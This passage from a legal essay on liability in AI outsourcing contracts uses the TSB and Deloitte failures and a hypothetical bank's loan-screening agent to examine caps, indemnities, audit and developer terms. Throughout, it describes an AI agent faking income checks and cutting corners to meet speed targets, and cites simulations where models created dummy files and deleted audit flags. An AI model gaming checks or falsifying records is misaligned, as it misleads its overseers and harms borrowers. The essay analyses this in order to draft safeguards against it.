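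Unusually for an outsourcing failure, TSB's accounts show how the loss was split. TSB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018* puts the cost of the disruption that year at £330.2 million, including compensation, fraud and extra staff. The bank could recover from Sabis only up to the caps in their two contracts, and it provisionally agreed on £153.0 million. TSB (2020) reported a further £35.6 million of charges and another £39.6 million of recovery in 2019. Over the two years, TSB recovered £192.6 million of £365.8 million, or about 53%, before any insurance. Sabadell owned both companies, so the agreement mostly decided whose accounts would show the loss. An unrelated vendor would have had much more reason to resist paying.

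According to the Bank of England, TSB also paid fines of £29.75 million to the Financial Conduct Authority and £18.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), after discounts for settling. Neither regulator could take enforcement action against Sabis, as Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* points out, so they fined the bank for managing Sabis badly.

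The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) separately fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Before the launch, Sabis had sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished and Sabis's suppliers had attached caveats to their assurances. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes parts of the letter as statements of "good intention" and not of completed work. Abarca gave the board a single paragraph vouching for the letter, but not the letter itself. The subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but he could not rely on that because nobody had checked whether Sabis had examined the subcontractors' assurances critically.

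An AI vendor can easily write the same kind of letter. If the loan vendor tells the bank that its agent has "passed all safety tests", the bank should ask which version the vendor tested, on how many files, what failures it found, and whether the tests resembled live work. TSB's supplier tested one data centre, although two would be running in live use. A loan agent that checks every payslip in a quiet test may behave differently when it has a backlog.

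### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal employment department on an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that did not contain it. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

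The refund was just under A$100,000, less than a quarter of the price. Taxpayers bore the rest, although the department kept the corrected report and said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte is not known to have recovered anything from the companies that supplied the model.

Nobody tested the contract in court, so the refund shows only what two parties with a continuing relationship were willing to accept. The failure was easy to verify, since anyone could look up a citation and see that it did not exist. The parties also based the remedy on the fee, which was tolerable for a report that the department could correct. It would not be tolerable if officials had already cut someone's benefits because of an invented court judgment.

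### Applying the decisions to one loss

Suppose the German bank discovers the faked income checks and stops using the agent. It spends €4 million on re-checking loans, pays customers €6 million and loses €5 million in profit that it expected from faster lending. English law governs the contract, which has an exclusion like IBM's, a cap of €8 million and the wording from the Topalsson case. The bank still owes the vendor €2 million. If the vendor has broken a clear promise to check incomes, the calculation runs like this:

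| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Total loss | €15 million |
| Remove lost profit, which the contract excludes | €10 million |
| Apply the cap | €8 million |
| Subtract the unpaid invoices | €6 million |

The bank receives €6 million and keeps the €2 million it owed, so it bears €7 million of the loss. The vendor would probably also argue that payments to customers are an indirect loss that the contract excludes. If it won, the bank could claim only the €4 million for re-checking, and the cap would no longer matter.

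Suppose the bank can prove that the vendor lied about its testing to win the contract. The cap no longer applies, and the bank can claim the full €10 million for re-checking loans and making payments to customers. It still cannot claim the €5 million, because damages for deceit put the victim where it would have been without the lie, and without the lie the bank would not have had the agent. Proving the lie therefore adds about €2 million to the bank's claim, far less than it added to Sky's, because the agreed cap was already close to the provable loss.

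A fine from the bank's supervisor would come on top of these figures. The bank would struggle to pass it on, because courts are reluctant to let a company recover a penalty for its own fault.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Clorox can point to a written procedure and say that a person ignored it. The comparison with the loan desk is close if the bank wrote down the income check, but weaker if the agent finds a shortcut that no procedure mentions. For example, the agent could follow every written step, including opening every payslip as the contract requires, but treat the applicant's best month as the usual salary because it has learned that this moves files faster. Cognizant's staff can also explain under oath why they acted as they did, whereas a model's later explanation may not describe what drove its behaviour.

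Courts can ask whether the vendor tested the model sensibly, monitored it in use and responded to warnings, without having to judge the model itself. The TSB case supports this approach. The PRA listed the direct technical causes, which were mistakes in configuration, capacity and coding, in one sentence. It based its penalty on planning, testing and supervision, and did not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular fault. Similarly, a claimant in English negligence law must show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. A vendor that scores its agent on speed can foresee that the agent will cut some corner. In simulations by Li and colleagues, most models broke rules to meet targets, which makes that risk even harder to deny.

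Even if a vendor tested carelessly, a bank may struggle to prove that this caused its loss. The PRA could penalise TSB for losing a chance to find the errors, but a bank that sues its vendor for careless testing usually has to prove that a proper test would more likely than not have revealed the problem. If an AI agent fakes the check on one file in a thousand, a test of 60 files has only a 6% chance of including a fake (1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058). The vendor would have to test 693 files before the chance passed 50%. A judge would have to decide how often the agent faked checks before launch and how large a test a careful vendor would have run, with little settled practice to go by.

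TSB also had to comply with detailed outsourcing rules, and the PRA could measure its conduct against them. A retailer that outsources its hiring to an AI vendor may have only a promise of "reasonable care" in its contract. For such a client, the strength of the reply depends on which testing duties the contract specifies.

The law of deceit is even harder to apply to AI. The loan agent writes false statements in thousands of files, but a claim like Sky's needs a person who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related question about trading software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, in trades the exchange then tried to cancel. The court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, because the software always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody programs a language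 model's choices line by line, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge would decide the claim. The false entries alone would probably not remove the vendor's liability cap, but the cap might not apply if a manager at the vendor learned of them and kept sending the files to Frankfurt.

### Why reported cases are an unusual sample

A court set the final sum in the dispute between Soteria and IBM, but several of the other disputes ended in a negotiated figure. Sky and EDS's owner settled after the judgment but before the judge had finished assessing damages. TSB and Sabis also negotiated, as did Deloitte and the Australian government. Even less is public about most outsourcing disputes, because the parties either settle before anyone files a claim or go to arbitration, where hearings and awards are usually confidential.

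Cases that reach judgment are not typical of outsourcing disputes. In 1984 the American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when they can predict the result and to litigate when they can't. If that is right, ambiguous clauses are overrepresented in reported cases. A client with a €20 million loss and a clearly worded €8 million cap has little reason to sue for more than €8 million, and the €12 million it absorbs is never made public. Caps probably hold in most disputes, though a bank that read only *BSkyB v EDS* might conclude that they are fragile.

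Decided cases also skew toward large disputes. Sky could justify a 110-day trial because it was claiming £709 million. The loan vendor earns €8 million a year from the bank, and a trial on that scale could cost more than the bank would win. The two companies are more likely to settle privately, starting from the cap.

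## Writing the liability terms between client and vendor

The German bank's best chance to change who bears a loss is before it signs, because any settlement would probably start from the liability cap. Under ordinary software terms, the bank will bear most of the loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers usually provide software "as is" and tell customers not to rely on AI outputs, which for an agent include its actions. A bank can hardly use a loan agent without relying on those actions.

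Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) suggests modeling agentic AI contracts on those for business process outsourcing, in which a client hires another firm's staff to do a job such as paying invoices. These contracts define the work and the limits of the staff's authority, and they make the vendor liable for bad work.

### Targets that reward the wrong behaviour

Negotiations usually start with the scope of the work and how to measure it. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) gives an example of a contract that shares the gains from automation. If each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the client, the vendor could receive $50 of that as a bonus. Under those terms, if the agent at the loan desk stopped doing a 40-second income check, the bank would pay the vendor a $2,000 monthly bonus for the failure.

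A quality target helps only if the agent can't meet it by writing a false record. Some of Li and colleagues' simulated workplaces have weak controls, such as a script that looks for a safety log but doesn't check whether its data are genuine. Agents created dummy files to get past controls like these, and deleted audit flags. The bank should therefore count an income check as done only if the software around the agent has logged that the agent opened a payslip. It should also pay for speed only in months when a sample of files passes inspection.

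The bank also needs to know what the vendor rewards during tuning. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies, require the supplier to document what the system "is designed to optimise for" and whether its performance metrics are appropriate. Under such a clause, the loan vendor would have had to document that it scored the agent on speed, and the bank might have asked how that would affect slow checks.

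### Reasonable care, error rates and forbidden actions

Outsourcing vendors commonly promise to work in a professional and workmanlike manner. If the promise covers only the engineers, the bank has to prove what careful engineers would have done. Mayer Brown would extend it to the agent's own work "as if performed by people", which makes it much stronger. A clerk who recorded an income check without looking at a payslip would clearly have done bad work, so the bank would not need an expert on tuning agents. The promise is weaker for behaviour with no human counterpart, such as approving slightly more loans whenever the queue is long, a pattern that shows up only across thousands of files.

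A measured error rate is easier to apply. Mayer Brown's examples include a promise to process 99% of invoices correctly. At a desk that handles 100,000 applications a year, the same promise would allow 1,000 wrong files, and a misread payslip would count the same as an invented check. The invented checks may also be concentrated among applicants with missing documents, the applicants a lender most needs to check. Confirming a low error rate also takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of files are wrong, the bank would have to examine 299 files without finding an error (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 benchmark runs, but because the runs covered only 40 scenarios, they calculate that it might still fail in up to 8.8% of such scenarios.

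The parties can also list what the agent must never do and when it must ask a person. At the loan desk, they could prohibit the agent from recording an income check without opening a document. A single faked entry would then breach the contract, however careful the vendor had been. Mayer Brown expects vendors to accept such warranties more readily if the limits are precise. However, a list doesn't cover situations that nobody thought of when writing it.

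The three standards give different results for the same agent:

| What the agent does | Care, judged like a clerk's work | 99% accuracy | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the income check in 0.5% of files | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Misreads the payslip in 2% of files | Depends on how often a careful clerk would | Breach | No breach |
| Opens every payslip but treats the best month as the usual salary | Probably a breach | Breach, if the bank compares salaries with payslips | No breach, unless listed |

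The bank should ask for all three. The list covers the failures the bank fears most, the error rate covers ordinary mistakes, and the duty of care covers failures nobody predicted.

### Approved models and later changes

The vendor will want to change the agent long before the contract ends. Mayer Brown suggests letting it choose among tools that the contract lists or the client has already approved, and requiring consent for others. A joint process would cover material changes to model versions, prompts, permissions and decision rules. The Society for Computers and Law's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, points out that a vendor that needs consent for every change to a continuously learning system may be in breach simply because the system works as designed.

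The loan vendor retunes its agent every month, so for routine tuning the bank could require only notice and a fresh run of a fixed set of test files. The bank should insist that the vendor get its consent before switching to a new base model or changing what the agent is scored on. Lawyers can easily overlook the scoring because engineers treat it as part of the training setup, not the product.

### Testing and human review

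A generative model can respond differently to the same input, so one successful test proves little. The EU model clauses require the supplier to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the client's environment if the client asks. For the loan desk, testing should include a day with a backlog. The contract should also state that passing the test does not release the vendor from liability for behaviour the test could not reveal.

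The Society for Computers and Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) require the supplier in a custom project to keep its test records. The drafters also raise the idea of presuming the supplier liable if it does not. This could spare the client from having to prove that a proper test would have found the problem.

Vendors have a good reason to ask for human review because it moves risk to the client. Mayer Brown suggests a carve-out under which the vendor's indemnity would not cover an action that the agent referred to the client's staff and they expressly approved. This is fair if the reviewer saw the evidence, but the bank's loan officers saw files in which the income check was marked as complete. The bank should add a term that an approval counts only if the agent gave the reviewer accurate information.

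The bank should also refuse a review duty it can't carry out. Reviewing 100,000 files a year at twenty minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 full-time employees, who would repeat much of the work the bank had paid the vendor to do. If the bank promises to review every file and then samples 60, it gives the vendor a defence.

### Audit, stopping and reporting

Traditional audit rights let a client visit the vendor's offices and question its staff. The Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers expect visits and interviews to reveal less when an AI system does the work, so records matter more. Mayer Brown lists logs, prompts, model versions and test results, and would give the client access to them for some time after the contract ends. The loan bank should add to that list the scoring rules and the instructions given to the Kenyan graders. Under the EU model clauses, the client may audit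 once a year and after any substantial modification. The client normally pays the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes nothing if the audit finds a breach.

Companies negotiate over who may stop the agent and at whose expense. The Society for Computers and Law's 2023 wording for off-the-shelf products lets the supplier stop the system whenever the supplier reasonably considers this necessary, with no refund for the customer. Its wording for custom systems requires the supplier to stop them on the customer's instructions, and the supplier can also be required to restore an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the fault. If the agent learned to skip checks in its first round of tuning, the vendor would have to go back to a version from before that round, or the bank would need people to take over. The bank should be able to stop the agent on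 reasonable suspicion, because the agent would otherwise go on approving loans during the weeks it could take to prove a breach.

The Society for Computers and Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* from October 2024 go further than the AI Act on reporting, with an optional definition of a serious incident that includes "reasonably suspected" ones. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A faked income check doesn't clearly fit any of these, but the parties can add their own examples. The bank could add "any recorded check without a supporting document". Reporting such an entry may expose the vendor to a claim, so the bank could offer a lower liability cap for failures that the vendor reports within two days of noticing them.

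### Repair and indemnities

When an ordinary outsourced service fails, the vendor looks for the root cause and carries out a repair plan. The Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers warn that with AI it may be impossible to identify the cause, and a fix may require a major overhaul. The bank can avoid this problem by defining repair as a result the agent must achieve. For example, the contract could let the bank leave without paying an exit fee unless the agent passes the agreed test again within 30 days. Repairing the agent doesn't correct the loans it has already approved, so the vendor should also have to re-check the affected files at its own cost.

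Vendors often offer service credits, which are discounts the client gets when the vendor misses a target, and may want them to be the client's only remedy. A 5% credit on the loan vendor's monthly fee would be about €33,000, while re-checking loans and compensating customers cost the bank €10 million in the earlier example.

Indemnities matter most when third parties make claims. Suppliers of standard software often cover only claims that their product infringes intellectual property. The EU model clauses add data protection and "equivalent rights". If a borrower makes a claim over an unaffordable loan, that wording might cover a complaint about inaccurate personal data, but probably not a claim based on lending law. The bank should therefore ask for an indemnity against claims arising from actions the agent takes in breach of its limits, as Mayer Brown proposes. In return, it could accept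 exclusions for its own faulty data and configuration errors. If the vendor refuses to cover inaccurate or biased outputs, an article in the National Law Review suggests using the refusal to negotiate for bias detection or human review.

### Caps and excluded losses

Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, written for financial firms, gives the main reason for a higher liability cap on AI failures, which is that they can be systemic. A badly tuned agent can make the same mistake in every file, whereas a careless clerk spoils only their own. The law firm expects suppliers to propose the normal cap for most claims and a higher one for losses specific to AI. It also thinks a client can justify stronger liability terms if the supplier crosses a "red line" agreed in advance.

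The contract has to state how its liability caps combine. If the general cap is €8 million and the cap for false records is €16 million, the vendor's maximum liability could be €16 million or €24 million, depending on whether the second cap includes the first. The parties also have to decide whether each cap applies per year or over the whole contract, since a failure may begin in one year and be discovered in the next.

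Many contracts also exclude liability for whole kinds of loss. Clifford Chance notes that these are often the losses a defective agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits, lost data and damage to reputation. The bank is unlikely to get all of these exclusions removed, but it can ask for a list of costs that the vendor must pay despite them, such as re-checking files, compensating customers and hiring temporary staff. That is safer than relying on a court to read the exclusions narrowly.

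### Why "wilful" fits people better than models

Some contracts lift the liability cap for gross negligence or wilful default. A court can still find gross negligence when an agent fails, because it can examine how badly the vendor's staff tested and supervised the agent. Wilful default is harder to apply. If a clerk at the vendor had faked the income checks, the bank could argue wilful default, but when an agent fakes them, there may be nobody whose intention counts.

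Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* summarises a July 2026 statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its acts as an employer is for an employee's. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the panel's view that liability for deceit depends on what a person knew, intended or was reckless about. A court would probably interpret "wilful" in a contract similarly.

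An agent's records can confuse the question of intent. After running their benchmark, Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own conduct, and the models often called it unethical. In a dispute, such an answer would not show that anyone at the vendor had intended the conduct, even though it would look like a confession.

The parties can avoid the problem by tying the higher cap to an act, such as recording a check that did not happen, rather than a state of mind. Few vendors would accept unlimited liability on that basis, since even a well-tuned model may occasionally make a false entry. Vendors might accept it for cases where a manager learns of the false entries and lets the agent continue.

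### Regulatory fines

A contract can't move a company's legal duties to somebody else. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #20* (2025) explains that an indemnity can redistribute the cost of a breach of the AI Act between the parties but cannot override the provider's obligations. The Society for Computers and Law cautions in its AI Act clauses that a fine may be hard to pass on. The bank should still ask for related costs, such as outside investigators and any re-checking the supervisor orders, because they are easier to recover and may exceed the fine.

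### Giving each party the risks it controls

Clients argue that the vendor chose to use AI, picked the model and is in the best position to test it. If an AI coding tool leaves a security hole in the software, they think the vendor should be as liable as if a programmer had made the mistake. Vendors reply that AI outputs are probabilistic and depend heavily on what the client supplies. A vendor that builds a financial model doesn't want to pay for errors if the client gave it bad data or skipped a review that the contract required.

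Vendors also object that their fees are too small for open-ended liability, especially when the damage appears long after delivery. This is a serious objection. If the loan vendor keeps 10% of its €8 million fee as profit, a €16 million claim would cost it twenty years of profit from the bank.

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, a blog post by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes a compromise that separates the risk of producing a deliverable from the risk of using it. The vendor would be liable for a security hole that was in the code when the vendor delivered and tested it. The client would bear the risk if it changed the code without retesting it or ran it in an untested environment. Similarly, the vendor would have to build a financial model to specification, and the client would be responsible for decisions based on its own flawed data or made without the agreed sign-off.

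Ordinary defects would stay under the general cap, and the vendor would first get a chance to correct them. Higher caps could apply to specific risks such as data protection and regulatory violations. The proposal is reasonable for code and reports, which the vendor hands over on a set date. It is harder to apply to the loan agent, which the vendor never hands over. The vendor runs and retunes the agent while the bank uses its recommendations, so no clear point separates production from use.

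### When control is shared

Mayer Brown supports the same principle but concedes that it will often be difficult to apply, because many causes of failure are not fully under any one party's control. For example, 4% of the payslips the bank sends might be unreadable scans, and the agent, tuned for speed, might mark those as checked. That failure would not happen without both the bad scans, which the bank controls, and the tuning, which the vendor controls.

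Morgan Lewis would exclude the vendor's liability where a claim "results from customer-supplied inputs". Read broadly, the exclusion would excuse the vendor completely, even though a sound agent would have flagged the bad scans. It should reduce the vendor's liability only to the extent that the bank's data caused the loss, and it should not apply if the agent concealed the problem. Mayer Brown's conditions for relief when a client fails to do its part would also help. They require the vendor to report the problem promptly, explain its effect, limit the damage where reasonable and confirm through a root-cause analysis that the problem caused the failure, so a vendor that never mentioned the scans would not qualify.

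The principle gives even less guidance if nobody foresaw the behaviour. It assigns risk to the party that could make a decision, but nobody decided that the agent should treat an applicant's best month as the usual salary. The contract then needs a fallback rule. One argument for placing the risk on the vendor is that the vendor can compare the agent's behaviour across clients and run experiments on the agent. English law may also favour holding the vendor liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. An argument for placing the risk on the bank is that it decides how many loans to put through the agent and, as a lender, can set money aside for bad loans more easily than a software firm can.

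A sensible fallback is for the vendor to bear the loss from an unexplained failure, up to the cap, unless it proves that something under the bank's control caused the failure. The bank would bear the rest. The rule is rough, but it gives the vendor, which has the most technical information, a reason to investigate, and it leaves the bank with a reason to sample files.

### Published templates

The EU model clauses and the Society for Computers and Law's AI Act clauses are useful starting points. They differ in several ways that affect the loan desk:

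| Term | EU model clauses for high-risk AI | Society's AI Act clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before delivery, against thresholds set in advance | Before delivery, for consistent performance and legal compliance |
| Changes | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Written agreement to changes that affect the system's legal status |
| Stopping | Stop button or similar procedure | Suspension after a material breach of listed clauses |
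| Reporting | Supplier reports and corrects non-conformity | Both parties report serious incidents, optionally including suspected ones |
| Indemnities | Intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights | Intellectual property |
| Liability cap | None | None |

The EU model clauses for AI procurement are meant to be part of a larger contract, so the parties have to negotiate the liability cap elsewhere. The clauses are not binding, and although they were written for public buyers, Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* recommends them to private companies too. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and criticises the accompanying commentary for giving little guidance on how to fit the clauses into a full contract. The lack of guidance is a serious gap for a client worried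 about liability.

The Society's clauses reflect the AI Act as it stood on 11 October 2024, so anyone who uses them now has to add the July 2026 amendments. The short version of the clauses also wouldn't let the bank enforce the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, because the provider promises only to comply with its obligations under the Act, and those duties don't apply until then. In the long version, the provider promises, for example, that it has a risk management system that meets the requirements of Article 9, and the bank could enforce that promise from the day of signing. Neither version would require the vendor to ask before scoring the agent on speed, unless the change affected the system's legal status.

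### What companies have signed

The largest survey is the *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) by Common Paper, a company that publishes free standard contracts. It covers 16,140 signed agreements, including non-disclosure agreements, sent by 2,223 companies. Of the cloud service contracts signed in the year to June 2026, 96% capped liability at one times the fees, and only 6.9% had a higher cap for some claims. The share with unlimited liability for some claims, typically gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud, rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year. AI was mentioned in 53% of the contracts, and some vendors had added terms making the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of outputs.

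These contracts are mostly software subscriptions under US law, and all the companies started from the same template, so their terms are probably more uniform than the market's. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a firm that rates contracts. Of the AI vendors in the sample, 88% capped their own liability and 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software subscriptions. Mack does not state how many AI contracts were in the sample, so small differences may mean little.

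Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) covers deals more like the loan desk's. It searched more than 670 publicly filed agreements for technology services and development signed since the start of 2023, and AI-specific terms rarely appeared. Companies usually file only contracts that matter to their investors, so the results are weak evidence about smaller deals. Together, the surveys suggest that the bank would be asking for unusual terms. However, the bank has more leverage than most software customers because it is paying €8 million a year for a custom service.

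### Rewriting a weak clause

The bank's first draft might contain this clause:

> The Vendor shall use reasonable care in screening applications and shall complete 95% of them within ten minutes. Service credits are the Bank's only remedy for poor performance.

Skipping income checks makes it easier to meet the ten-minute target, so the vendor would probably owe no credits at all. A stronger version could read:

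> 1. The Vendor shall screen every application as a careful loan officer would, whether a person or an AI agent does the work.
> 2. The agent shall not record an income check unless it has opened a readable payslip or bank statement. If it cannot open one, it shall pass the file to a person.
> 3. Each month the Bank shall inspect 300 files chosen at random. The Vendor earns its speed bonus only if at most one of them contains an unsupported income check.
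> 4. The Vendor shall obtain the Bank's written consent before it changes the base model or the measures it uses to score the agent.
> 5. The Vendor shall tell the Bank within 24 hours if it suspects a breach of paragraph 2. The Bank may stop the agent at any time on reasonable suspicion.
> 6. If the Vendor breaches paragraph 1 or 2, it shall pay for re-checking the affected files and for the Bank's reasonable payments to customers, up to €16 million in total. This limit does not apply if a manager of the Vendor knew of the breach and let the agent continue.
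> 7. The Vendor's liability falls to the extent it proves that the Bank's data or instructions caused the loss, provided it promptly warned the Bank of any problem it could have noticed.

An agent that faked 5% of its checks would almost never pass the monthly inspection, while one that faked 0.1% would pass about 96% of the time. The inspection would take the bank about 100 hours a month. Paragraph 2 would not catch an agent that opened every payslip and used the best month, but paragraph 1 probably would.

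The vendor will probably ask for a higher fee or a lower limit in paragraph 6. If the bank has to give something up, it should accept a lower limit before it weakens paragraphs 2 to 5. Those paragraphs can stop the agent after a few weeks of bad loans, when the loss may still be well below either limit.

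## Passing liability on to subcontractors and model developers

If the vendor accepts more liability to the bank, it will want its suppliers to share that liability. Outsourcing lawyers usually try to do this with a flow-down clause, which requires the vendor to impose the client's terms on its suppliers. The bank's contract could, for example, require the vendor to put the same reporting deadline and audit rights into its contracts with the US model developer and the Kenyan grading firm.

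The clause doesn't give the bank a claim against either supplier, because a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. If the Kenyan graders approve files that lack payslips, the bank has to claim from the vendor, and the vendor from the Kenyan firm. Each contract's cap limits only the claim made under it. The bank also needs a term that makes the vendor liable for its suppliers' work as if it had done the work itself. Otherwise the vendor can argue that it passed the terms on as promised and that a supplier broke them.

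### Why flow-down clauses fail

The Kenyan firm might accept almost any terms to keep the work, but it could not pay a large claim. If it promised to cover €12 million but owned only €300,000 of assets, the vendor could recover at most €300,000.

The model developer could pay but has little reason to accept the vendor's terms, because it sells the same access to thousands of customers on standard terms and the loan vendor spends only €0.6 million a year with it. Developers do impose such terms when they are the customer. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) binds its subcontractors and covers every system, employee and process that handles confidential data. OpenAI offers much less as a supplier. The May 2025 version of its services agreement lets customers request a copy of its latest security audit reports once a year. DORA requires the bank to have audit rights over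 subcontractors that support a critical function, so the vendor would have to negotiate for more.

Vendors often pass terms in the opposite direction, from the developer to the client. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the customer to the current version of Anthropic's commercial terms. The AI vendor IPsoft similarly requires its customers to follow third-party terms. A bank that signs such a contract accepts a developer's restrictions and disclaimers but may get no claim against the developer in return.

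The contracts also run for different periods. Anthropic can change its terms or end the agreement on 30 days' notice, while the vendor may have promised the bank five years of service. A vendor that promises never to change the base model without the bank's consent may be unable to keep that promise, because the developer controls the model.

A careful vendor will therefore ask for an exception for third-party models, perhaps offering to pass on only what it recovers from the developer. The bank should refuse, because under that term it would receive at most €0.6 million for any failure the vendor could attribute to the model.

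### What the model developers' terms cover

Model developers' indemnities mostly cover intellectual property. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends customers against claims that their paid use of the service, or its outputs, infringes someone's intellectual property. This indemnity doesn't cover a borrower's claim over an unaffordable loan. It also excludes infringement claims to the extent that they arise from combining the model with other companies' technology, as the loan agent does.

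OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar exclusion for outputs that the customer modifies or combines with other products, and another for customers who ignore or disable safety features. Google Cloud covers intellectual property claims over both its training data and the outputs. Its list of services covered by the output protection names Google's own models, such as Gemini, so a vendor that uses another company's model through Google Cloud can't assume that the protection applies. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that Microsoft had also introduced intellectual property protection for outputs, with exclusions, by the end of 2023.

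Customers also give indemnities, which can be wider. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its applications, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If borrowers sued OpenAI over the loan agent, the vendor would have to cover OpenAI's damages without limit. The vendor could recover no more than a year's fees on its own claims against OpenAI, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the customer's data or about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

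Anthropic limits its liability to the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement counts the 12 months before the event that gave rise to the liability, which can make the cap very low. The vendor pays about €50,000 a month, so if the event came two months after launch, the cap would be about €100,000, even if the losses continued for years. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement. According to a machine-generated summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the agreement dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, the exclusion of indirect losses and the intellectual property indemnity. Another ConductAtlas page describes a 12-month cap for Google Cloud.

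The vendor has to prove a breach before any liability cap matters. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate. OpenAI does promise, in its May 2025 terms, that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but this would help the vendor only if the documentation included a relevant commitment. Either company could also argue that the vendor's debt to the bank is an indirect loss, which both exclude.

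Developers have recently added terms about agents. OpenAI's terms have covered its personal agents, called Dots, since about the end of September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The November version of OpenAI's service terms makes customers responsible for the actions of Dots and "related agentic features", and for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. It is unclear whether "related agentic features" includes an agent that a vendor builds on OpenAI's model. The vendor would gain little from arguing that it doesn't, because OpenAI's general agreement already made customers solely responsible for how they use outputs. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review outputs.

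According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October 2026 and widened the customer's indemnity to cover breaches involving agents. Customers may not use the agents for "high-risk activities". That is Google's own contract term, so a vendor should check its definition rather than assume it matches the AI Act's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
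| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Cap | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct (May 2025 version) | 12 months' fees, with no stated exception for gross negligence | 12 months' fees |
| Agents | Customer responsible for their actions and oversight | Customer responsible for all account activity | Restrictions on use and customer's indemnity extend to agents |
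| Governing law | Irish for EEA, Swiss and UK customers, otherwise Californian (May 2025 version) | Irish for EEA, Swiss and UK customers, otherwise Californian | Depends on the billing address |

An Indian vendor that buys from Anthropic therefore has a contract under Californian law and must arbitrate in San Francisco, while English law may govern its contract with the bank. An English court could find that the agent was defective and order the vendor to pay, and a Californian arbitrator could then find that the model worked as promised, so the vendor could not recover the money from Anthropic. If the vendor bought the model through a German subsidiary, Irish law would apply and the arbitration would take place in Dublin.

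### What Article 25(4) requires

From December 2027, the AI Act will require suppliers to agree to give some of the help that vendors struggle to negotiate. Under the amended Article 25(4), as reproduced by the European Commission, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the list by name.

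The provision doesn't determine who pays, so the US developer could sign a detailed agreement on sharing information and still keep its liability cap of €0.6 million. If it then failed to hand over a test result it had promised, the vendor would have a clearer claim for breach of contract, but the cap would still apply.

Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The vendor therefore needs no agreement with the developer of a free program it uses to read scanned payslips, but it does need one with the developer of a free general-purpose model it uses to build the loan agent. That agreement may be hard to get, because the vendor can download the model without contacting the developer, who earns nothing from the vendor and has little reason to negotiate. If the agreement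 capped the developer's liability based on the fees the vendor pays, the cap would be zero.

The Kenyan firm has no role of its own under the Act, so an authority probably couldn't act against it directly. Its grading is still arguably a "service" used in the system. The vendor should get the agreement because its compliance may depend on records that only the Kenyan firm has.

The Act also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. The terms must be free of charge, and the Office must consider the contractual requirements of particular sectors. Terms for banks could sensibly include the audit rights that DORA requires. A developer could still refuse the model terms, but a vendor could cite them as evidence that its requests are normal.

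### Who has to share information, and how much

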